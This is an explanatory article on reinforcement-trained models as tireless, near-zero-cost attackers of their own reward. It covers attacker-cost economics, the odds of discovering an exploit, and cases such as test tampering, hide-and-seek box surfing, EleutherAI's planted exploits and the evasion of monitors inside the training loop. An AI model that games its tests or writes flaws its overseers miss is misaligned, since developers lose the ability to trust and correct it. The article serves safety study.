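# Reinforcement-trained AI models as near-zero-cost, tireless attackers

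## What attacker cost does in security, and why a model in training may not pay it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers use it to teach language models to write software, solve mathematical problems and operate computers. Sometimes a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by altering the tests that check its code, which researchers call reward hacking. In one AI safety argument, a model trained this way is like a burglar who loses nothing when a break-in fails. The model makes an enormous number of attempts, training keeps whatever works, and no expense, fear or fatigue stops the search. Most ordinary computer systems are safe because attacking them costs more than it returns. If the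 comparison holds, developers cannot count on that protection.

In this section, the policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts that rule. An attempt is one complete try at a task (a "rollout" in machine-learning papers). The reward is the score that training gives an attempt, as a stand-in for what the developers want. An exploit is a way to obtain reward, or to get past a restriction, that the designers did not intend. A monitor is a program or model that inspects attempts and flags forbidden behavior. A safeguard is any restriction on what a model can do or reach, such as an isolated test environment.

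### How cost protects imperfect systems

Most computer systems contain flaws that a determined attacker could use, yet most of these systems survive. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson compared them to houses. Houses are easy to break into, but they are safe enough because their contents have limited value, locks keep out casual intruders, and, above all, the police catch burglars often enough to make burglary a poor way to earn a living. Bank vaults are perfect defenses, but they cost too much and are inconvenient, so people keep few things in them.

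Software, like houses, is never perfectly secure. A practitioner with more than twenty years of experience guessed, in *Security Mindset*, that only a few programs of any size could run a million-dollar bug bounty (a standing reward for reporting flaws) for a year without having to pay out. That is one person's judgment, but a calculation by Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, also suggests that a defender can search much longer than an attacker and still miss the bug the attacker finds. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1 percent. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, ten times what his rates imply.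 The corrected figures strengthen his case.)

What keeps people from using the holes is a sum that every profit-seeking attacker has to do. An attack is worth making when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that it succeeds, G is the gain if it does, and C is what it costs to make. Take a web shop with a flaw that would yield $20,000, and suppose that one attack in a hundred gets through and each takes $500 worth of work. The expected gain is $200, so the attacker loses $300 per attack on average and goes elsewhere. Now suppose a new tool cuts the work to $50. The same flaw earns $150 per attack, although nobody has touched the shop's software. At a cost of zero the condition holds for any p above zero, and the narrowest hole is worth trying.

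*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, by Schechter and Smith, adds punishment and discovery to the attacker's calculation. Its thief knows one unreported flaw in a widely installed product and robs one victim after another. The expected profit from each theft is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the monetary equivalent of the punishment. Each theft also has a probability P<sub>d</sub> of revealing the flaw to the defenders, who then patch it. The exploit therefore lasts 1/P<sub>d</sub> thefts on average and is worth the profit per theft divided by P<sub>d</sub>. With a 50 percent chance of success, $10,000 of loot, a 1 percent chance of conviction and a punishment equivalent to $100,000, each theft brings an expected $4,000. The exploit is then worth $40,000 if the chance of exposure is 10 percent, and $20,000 if it is 20 percent. A rational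 thief would pay no more than the exploit is worth to find the flaw, so the product is secure against this thief if its "cost to break", the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw in it, is higher than that.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, by the security researcher Cormac Herley, argues that internet users cannot all face the attacker that security textbooks often start from, one who keeps trying until something works, so that the defender must block everything. If there were two million attackers for two billion users, each attacker would have a thousand users to attack. A criminal who wants to stay in business also needs the average gain from an attack to exceed the average cost. Both averages include failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims worth attacking and turning access into money.

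Both costs are high. If a set of clues picks out a profitable victim nine times in ten when one person in a hundred is profitable, the same clues do so less than once in a thousand when one person in 100,000 is profitable. Turning access into money is also hard, and Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Most property on the internet is therefore safe because nobody finds it worth targeting. Herley also worked out that if attacks cost nothing, this constraint would vanish and a defender could not neglect any hole. He did not think attacks are ever free, and remarked that if spam were free to send, people would be asking why there is so little of it.

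Recent figures fit his account. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, states that attackers will exploit only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports that 495 flaws showed their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published, down from 1.9 percent a year before. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. Cost does not explain all of this, since some flaws offer an attacker nothing, vendors patch others in time, and some exploitation goes unnoticed. Still, cheaper discovery had not yet brought a higher rate of exploitation, which is what one would expect if finding a flaw is only part of the cost of an attack.

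Language models are lowering costs for the human attackers who use them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have left small programs alone. A model that finds simple flaws cheaply could make small programs worth attacking. Its mistakes hardly matter, because if 10 percent of the attacks fail because the flaw doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10 percent of the value.

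Even so, somebody pays for the failed runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model from the AI company Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. A criminal with such a model would still weigh that total against the expected return, as Herley's criminals do.

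### What a policy in training pays

A human attacker spends money on tools, stolen credentials and rented machines. Writing exploits also takes time, and professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits its model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. The work requires attention too, and people facing a long, tedious chain of steps make mistakes or give up. Attackers also risk prison, and working on one target leaves them less time for easier targets or honest work.

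To see which of these costs reach a policy, consider what happens in training. The policy receives a task, say a program to repair, and produces an attempt. A scoring program runs its tests and returns a number. The training algorithm then alters the policy's internal numbers slightly, so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those made in low-scoring attempts less so. Then the loop starts again with the altered policy. In the simplest form of the method, the average push that a behavior receives is

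(how often it occurs) × (its average reward − the average reward of all attempts)

Suppose honest attempts at a task score 0.2 on average and an exploit always scores 1. When the exploit appears in one attempt in a thousand, training's push towards it is about 0.0008. When it appears in one attempt in ten, the push is 0.072, ninety times as strong. An exploit found by chance therefore becomes a habit, spreading faster as it becomes more common, until it has replaced most of the alternatives.

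The expression has no term for money or boredom. Attempts use computing power, but the developer pays for it, and pays the same whether an attempt is honest or dishonest. The developer buys the attempts to teach the task, so any search for exploits adds no expense. Time matters only through the developer's limits on the length of an attempt, and punishment only if the developer builds a penalty into the score. The policy also avoids the two largest expenses of Herley's criminals. It does not need to look for a victim, because every attempt presents the same kind of scoring program, or to turn access into money, because the reward arrives at once.

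A model in training still bears one cost that human attackers bear, which is the reward it could have earned by using the attempt differently. A failed exploit earns little, and training then makes the policy less likely to repeat what it did. An exploit becomes more common only if its average reward, failures included, is higher than the average for all attempts at that task. On an easy task, where attempts average 0.9, training will eliminate an exploit that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. On a task so hard that attempts average 0.02, an exploit that works one time in twenty will become more common. Herley's comparison of averages therefore still applies, with forgone reward in place of cost, but it protects the scoring of hard tasks least.

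### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, and with the cases that test each one, the argument runs as follows.

1. An attempt costs the policy nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, shows what an attempt costs and who pays for it.
2. Training makes a very large number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplies a count. A large count need not turn up an exploit, however, and two other cases bear on when it does: agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and coding models trained by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI.
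3. Training keeps successes and amplifies them. The hide-and-seek agents and the EleutherAI models test this under laboratory conditions. Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, tests it where the reward comes from the reactions of live users.
4. Nothing frightens the policy or tires it. Experiments in which an imperfect monitor imposes penalties show whether training can supply a substitute for fear. For fatigue the evidence comes from a long-running OpenAI model and from an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
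5. Therefore raising the cost of an exploit does not protect the reward, the monitor or the safeguard. Password guessing and fuzzing (bombarding a program with random input until it crashes) test this step, because attempts there were cheap long before language models. Tests by the security company Gray Swan and a study of reward-seeking show whether developers have managed to reduce cheating in practice.

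The last step is the weakest, because "cost" covers two things. A defense may make an attack expensive or tedious for someone who could carry it out, or it may make the attack less likely to work however patient the attacker is. Only the first kind depends on the attacker being put off by expense or tedium. Anthropic's researchers made this distinction after testing their model against operating systems. They wrote that defenses that work mainly through friction may weaken considerably against attackers who can use models for the tedious steps, while hard barriers keep their value. In several thousand scans of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, their model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defense.

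It is not always easy to tell which barriers are hard, though, because a barrier is hard only until someone finds a way around it. Anthropic's list of hard barriers includes the random placement of the kernel in memory, which hides the addresses an attacker needs. Some of the model's successful attacks, made from an ordinary user's account on the same machine, got around this by using a second flaw to read those addresses.

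For a policy in training, friction that lengthens an exploit without making it less likely to succeed doesn't reduce how strongly training reinforces it. Difficulty makes the exploit occur less often, and training can't reinforce an exploit that never occurs. The premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one in step 5: defenses that rely on the attacker's reluctance to spend time or resources will fail, but defenses that keep p very low may hold, depending on how many attempts they have to withstand.

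### Whether training is an adversary at all

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security. He argues that security is hard because attackers study defenses and change their methods, so a defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks today will soon stop almost none. A training algorithm, he says, does not adapt in this way, so if a technique gives a model good values 99 percent of the time, the algorithm will not change to defeat it. Pope grants that users attack deployed models, and that a model that had already turned out hostile would be a real adversary, but he denies that the possibility of such a model makes training adversarial now. He adds that models first trained on large amounts of human text tend to generalize from a limited signal as their developers intended, instead of gaming it. In the terms used above, these models start out with a low p.

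The reply is that selection can cause the same harm as an enemy even when there is no enemy. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay from an online forum on AI alignment, cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that the optimization matters more than the adversary. A system that enters strange states only by accident is far easier to secure than one in which some force steadily selects for them. The essay's best example is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who bred insects and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults. In some groups the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, though one might have expected them to restrain their breeding instead. In others the insects matured more slowly or laid fewer eggs. None of the insects was trying to thwart Wade. A group could end up with few adults in many ways, and he was selecting for low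 numbers regardless of how they came about.

The essayist generalizes from this to all safety measures. Each rests on assumptions, including that training can teach the desired behavior and will not teach undesired behavior. Only false assumptions can be exploited, and a process that searches widely for whatever works will tend to find them. The better it is at learning, the more it will find. Suppose developers reward a model for good code and penalize every vulnerability they detect. If the model once writes a vulnerability that they miss, even without meaning to deceive anyone, it gets full reward, and training pushes it slightly towards writing flaws that its overseers cannot see.

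This answers Pope on intent, but his point about the 99 percent is right for some defenses and wrong for others. If developers run a check once, after training, and its result never influences the model, then nothing has selected against that check. If it catches 99 percent of the model's bad behavior, it will keep doing so for that model. But if the same check is used inside the training loop, and attempts it flags lose their reward, then the 1 percent of exploits it misses are the ones that still earn reward. Training pushes the model towards those exploits and away from the rest, so the check's success rate falls even though no one has studied it. How far it falls depends on whether the policy ever produces an exploit that the check misses, and on whether honest work earns more reward. If p starts low, as Pope argues, the policy may not produce such an exploit for a long time, but with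 enough attempts a training run can become likely to find one even when p is very small.

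## How many attempts one training run makes, and what each costs: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

An exploit that turns up once in a million attempts will almost certainly appear in a run of five million attempts, but almost certainly not in a run of a thousand. DeepSeek published enough detail to work out how many attempts DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training. The company started from a general language model with 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning to copy. The model answered questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and simple programs scored its answers by comparing them with known solutions or by running the code against tests. They also gave credit for the right format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*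 that the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during the run.

### Five million attempts at four cents each

At each training step the policy received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, which makes 512 attempts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's first paper on the model. The total is therefore

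32 × 16 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 attempts.

In practice the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek split them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates. That makes 650 rounds of writing, with the same total number of answers.

According to the supplement to the Nature paper, the run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors for about 198 hours, or 101,000 processor-hours. DeepSeek priced this at $202,000, assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. Each attempt therefore cost 3.8 cents and took about 69 seconds of one processor's time, which covers both writing the attempt and updating the model. By comparison, the thousand runs in which Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD for flaws cost about $20 each. The R1-Zero figure excludes the cost of the model DeepSeek started from, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.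 Charging all of that to this run would raise the cost of an attempt to about $1.17, but DeepSeek had already spent the money before the first attempt began.

DeepSeek paid these sums, and they did not affect the policy's scores for accuracy or format. Some developers don't even penalize the policy for running out of time. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a 2026 run in which training ignored any attempt that hit the length limit. The first premise of the argument, that the policy loses nothing by making an attempt, therefore holds for R1-Zero, apart from the reward it misses on a wasted attempt.

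The cost does constrain the developer, who decides how long the search goes on. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that after releasing the open model of that name, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors. That is about 113,000 processor-hours, more than R1-Zero's whole run. A developer can also halt training, repair the scoring program and go back to an earlier copy of the model if an exploit is spreading, but only if they notice it.

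### Fewer, longer attempts in 2026

R1-Zero only wrote answers. Many newer models train as agents that operate a computer over many steps, and their attempts take much longer. *QwenGyre* (2026), a paper on a system for training on long tasks, describes attempts that last hours, involve hundreds of exchanges with the environment and process around a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Such runs can be short. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. Training took 108 steps on 64 Nvidia H200 processors. Each step had 16 tasks with 8 attempts per task, for a total of 13,824 attempts, about 1/385 of R1-Zero's number. The model still improved on all six outside benchmarks, in one case from 67.4 to 82.0 percent. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a run with a similar number of attempts, 12,800, which trained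 a model to search for information. The run took about 1,536 processor-hours, or about seven processor-minutes per attempt. At $2 per processor-hour, each attempt cost 24 cents, six times as much as one of R1-Zero's, although the model had only 9 billion parameters.

Other developers still make a million or more attempts in a training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at 1.2 million attempts across 21 kinds of environment. Nvidia gave software engineering a separate stage because, as *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains, those attempts are much slower to generate and would have held up the rest. For two later models, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) give a batch size of 8,192, with 16 attempts per question. If the batch size counts attempts, as DeepSeek's does, 650 such batches would equal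 R1-Zero's entire run. A developer doesn't have to be a large company to make this many attempts. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes 6,000 steps of training on science and mathematics questions with just two processors. If its batch size also counts attempts, that is between one and two million attempts, each limited to about 4,000 tokens.

The second premise, that training makes a very large number of attempts, is therefore true of only some runs. A run on short questions with automatic scoring can make millions of attempts on a modest budget, while a run on long agent tasks may make only thousands.

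### The chance of hitting on an exploit at least once

Let p be the chance that a single attempt hits on a particular exploit. The attempt misses with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The discovery probability, the chance that at least one attempt hits, is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e<sup>−pN</sup>, so it depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of hits in the whole run. The table compares a run of five million attempts, roughly R1-Zero's size, with one of 13,824.

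| Chance per attempt (p) | Expected hits in 5 million attempts | Discovery probability, 5 million attempts | Discovery probability, 13,824 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | 13% |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 99.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% | 0.14% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

The larger run is therefore almost sure to find a one-in-a-million exploit. The last row shows how quickly the odds fall when an exploit needs several steps. Suppose an exploit takes three steps, the policy happens to take each one independently once in a thousand attempts, and the exploit earns no reward until all three are in place. Its p is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, and five million attempts have only a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. If a defender adds another independent step of this kind,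 the chance falls by another factor of a thousand, and an attacker must pay for a thousand times as many attempts to compensate.

If training rewards each step separately, the search takes a few thousand attempts instead of a billion, plus however many are needed to make each step routine. The first step turns up after about a thousand attempts on average, and training can make it routine long before the policy needs the second. The second step then takes about another thousand attempts to find, and so does the third once the second is routine.

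Developers may accidentally reward the first steps of an exploit. To tamper with the tests that check its code, a model might have to find the test files, learn how the scoring program runs them, and change one. The first two steps are also useful in honest programming, so training on ordinary tasks can make them common. Multiplying the steps' initial probabilities would then greatly underestimate how likely the exploit has become.

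In the formula, N should include only attempts at tasks where the exploit exists. R1-Zero went through its set of questions 1.6 times, so each question received about 26 attempts on average. Any of the five million attempts could find a flaw in a scoring program that all the questions share, but only about 26 could find a flaw in the answer key of a single question. If the chance of exploiting that flaw is one in a million per attempt, the exploit will almost certainly never appear.

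The formula also counts an agent's whole attempt as one try, although the agent may take a hundred actions in it. After training, Kimi's median attempt on one benchmark of software features took 98 steps. If each of a hundred actions had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding the exploit, a run of 13,824 attempts would include about 1.4 million chances, and the probability of discovery would rise from 1.4 percent to about 75 percent. Longer attempts therefore partly make up for there being fewer of them.

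### From one success to a habit

Discovery alone does not change a model. The success also has to alter the policy enough to make the next one more likely, and how strongly it does so depends on the training method. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. An answer's "advantage", the number that determines how strongly training pushes towards it or away from it, is

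(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 succeeds and earns 1 while the other 15 earn 0. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. The successful answer's advantage is then √15, or about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. If eight of the 16 answers had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of 1, about a quarter as much. Exploits therefore gain most on hard questions, where honest answers seldom succeed.

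If all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Mehta and colleagues calculated how often this happens with groups of eight. If each attempt passes with probability q, the chance is q<sup>8</sup> + (1 − q)<sup>8</sup>, which is 43 percent when q is 0.1 and 66 percent when q is 0.05.

Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit to get some training signal from hard tasks, so an attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. This helps the model learn legitimate solutions, but it can also reinforce exploits, because a trick that fools a single check now raises the score, whereas under all-or-nothing scoring it would have had to fool all twelve. To stop attempts from gaining partial credit while breaking existing features, they gave a score of zero to any attempt at a repository task (a change to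 an existing body of code) that broke a test of what the software already did.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes it takes to establish a habit. They trained small language models on nine million puzzle games, simple enough that the researchers knew every probability. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. A failed key looks the same whether or not the lock has changed. If the lock rarely changes, the best policy is to switch to the hammer after two failures. The researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning to see whether the models would learn it.

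The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won predicted whether a run would learn the new behavior. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten learned it. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the usual action kept earning rewards and became more likely instead.

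In five million attempts, a one-in-a-million exploit has a 99 percent chance of appearing, but it appears only about five times, nearly always in different groups. If the threshold carried over to R1-Zero, the run would have less than one chance in ten of making the exploit a habit. For an even chance, the exploit would have to occur about once in 140,000 attempts. The threshold may well not carry over, because the models tested had at most 85 million parameters and changes to the training method moved it by a factor of up to three. Dividing by the standard deviation, the step that produces the advantage of 3.9, raised the number of successful groups a run needed by about half. The 3.9 therefore describes the weight of a success within its group, and does not by itself mean that the policy learns rare behavior faster.

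Other results from the same experiments are less reassuring for a defender. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Repeating the same problems also made learning more likely than the count predicted, because a behavior that succeeds once on a problem becomes more probable the next time that problem comes up. Runs tended to learn the switch for every kind of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none of the nine kinds and 53 for all nine. In one run the policy never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general rule to try the other tool. An exploit that generalized in this way would also spread to tasks where the policy had never found it, so the 26 attempts per question are not a reliable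 limit.

### Why learning goes further than picking the best attempt

A simpler way to exploit a scoring program is to leave the policy unchanged, make a million attempts and keep the best. This search is weaker than it sounds, because the best attempt is still something the unchanged policy writes about once in a million tries. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. Doubling the number of attempts adds only one bit, so using all the attempts in R1-Zero's run this way would give a little over 22 bits.

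Training achieves more with the same number of attempts because each update changes where the next search starts. If each step of the three-step exploit earns a reward, finding a one-in-a-thousand step takes about 10 bits of selection. Once training has made that step routine, the next 10 bits can go toward the second step, and 10 more toward the third. The total of 30 bits corresponds to behavior that the original policy would have produced once in a billion attempts. If each step took 35 successful groups to establish, as in the puzzle world, the whole sequence would need about 105,000 attempts, or 2 percent of R1-Zero's run, compared with around a billion for picking the best attempt from an unchanged policy.

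### How rewards fail under pressure

The exploits discussed so far are distinct tricks that an attempt either finds or misses. Some rewards have more gradual errors, which the policy can exploit without a rare discovery. Developers use a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, to score work that no simple program can check. Its errors are spread over all the answers it scores, so every attempt samples some of them, and selecting for high scores also selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

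The standard measurements of how the true quality of answers changes as a policy is trained against such a proxy come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

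They expressed the pattern in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy. For picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how much true quality the proxy's guidance initially buys and β how quickly its errors take over. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

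The work of Gao and colleagues also supports the contrast between picking and learning. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that it is only 12.8 in natural units, or 18.5 bits, for a million answers. In reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But not all of the extra divergence was exploitation. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than picking to achieve the same improvement or the same damage, and Gao and colleagues warned against using divergence to compare the two methods.

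For a defender, the most useful result was that larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were harder to exploit. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original version had no more effect than stopping training early. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy any more than one with 1.2 billion. This last result is weak evidence about present models because it compares only two sizes, both far less capable. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their policies were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and that the curves might not hold for policies that were.

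*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. Correcting for the tendency to favor long answers did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

DeepSeek met the same problem when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward went up while R1's performance on competitive programming problems went down. In response, DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps risked reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, it had used fixed rules instead of learned reward models from the start, so a policy could get undeserved reward there only by getting past an answer check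 or a set of tests.

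## When attempts find an exploit and when they do not: hide-and-seek agents and EleutherAI's coding models

The discovery formula takes p, the chance that one attempt finds an exploit, as given. In practice p depends on what the policy already tends to do, and two experiments show how widely it can vary. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found flaws in a physics simulation that its designers did not know about, while EleutherAI's coding models mostly missed flaws that the researchers had planted and given them hints about.

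### Hide-and-seek: 380 million games to one exploit

In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Seekers could not move at the start of a game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They learned only by playing against each other.

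*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six stages of hide-and-seek play, most of which developed in response to the previous stage.

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | early in training |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and walls | about 25 million |
| Seekers bring a ramp to the fort and climb in | about 100 million |
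| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | about 110 million |
| Seekers ride a box to the fort ("box surfing") | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later still |

Box surfing is possible because agents in the simulation move by applying a force to themselves, even when they are off the ground. A seeker that stands on a box and grips it therefore carries the box along. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes other physics exploits. Hiders found a way to force ramps out of the play area, and seekers found that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle launched them upward. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running.

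An untrained agent would almost never carry out the whole surfing sequence, which is to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it and push. Seekers learned it in pieces by competing with the hiders. When the hiders built forts, seekers earned more by climbing ramps to get in, so climbing became routine. Once the hiders were locking the ramps far away, a seeker that could climb but not reach the fort earned little, so any maneuver that occasionally got it there would have scored well above average. As the R1-Zero arithmetic showed, a three-step exploit is much easier to learn when each step earns a reward, and here those rewards arose from the hiders' defenses.

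Agents trained without this pressure achieved less. OpenAI also rewarded some agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, but these agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose instead of building shelters. The hide-and-seek agents learned to lock the ramps when each update used a batch of 32,000 or more samples of play, but with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 they never got that far in the games allotted to them. Baker and colleagues also saw fewer stages when they made the games less varied, and in a version of the game with food, the forts they expected never appeared.

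The hide-and-seek agents took nearly five times as many attempts to learn to build forts as DeepSeek made in R1-Zero's whole run, and about 71 times as many to learn box surfing. If a language model needed that many attempts to find an exploit, a run of R1-Zero's size would almost certainly end before the model found it.

### EleutherAI's 26 planted exploits

EleutherAI wanted models that hack so it could study how to detect and prevent hacking, but had trouble getting them. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker scores the same program for comparison. The easiest exploits require little more than inserting a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program,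 so the program can replace those inputs with a case with a known answer. Every problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

EleutherAI's researchers trained models from the open Qwen 3 family, chiefly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single attempts and attempts with feedback on a first try, and they varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. In every variation, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. The researchers measured hacking by the gap between the flawed checker's score and the secure one's. In the run they plotted, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The gap also overstates the hacking, because some of the flawed checkers had too few tests and passed honest programs with bugs.

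The models did learn to hack when the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI rejected this method because developers are unlikely to give such an instruction when they train a coding model. Still, it suggests that many of the exploits were within the models' reach and that the models were not looking for them. It helps to split p into two factors:

p = (chance that the policy looks for an exploit) × (chance that it finds one when it looks)

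The instruction brings the first factor close to 1. Without it, the Qwen models presumably spent nearly all their attempts trying to solve the problems. Honest solutions earned reward, so training made the models better at finding them.

A second experiment separates the two factors more clearly. EleutherAI used ordinary fine-tuning to train four models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 kinds. When asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, GPT-OSS, both found about 35 percent. Without the request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. If the request changed only whether the models looked for exploits, GPT-OSS looked about five times in seven without it, and Qwen less than once in seven. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable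 at exploits they could already find on request, although for a few kinds they showed some ability only afterwards.

The reason p is low matters to developers. If the exploit is hard to find, it stays hard until the model becomes more capable. If the model just doesn't search for it, a line in the prompt, a few hundred examples, or further training can change that. *Steering RL Training* describes runs in which one of the smaller Qwen 3 models did learn to hack.

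### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens them

EleutherAI's difficulty bears on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything it could not already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current methods mostly cannot. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is the discovery probability averaged over problems, with a correct solution in place of an exploit. For each problem they drew n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

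pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

They compared a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters before and after 450 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The figures are percentages.

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
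|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| New problems from the same collection | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| A different collection | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

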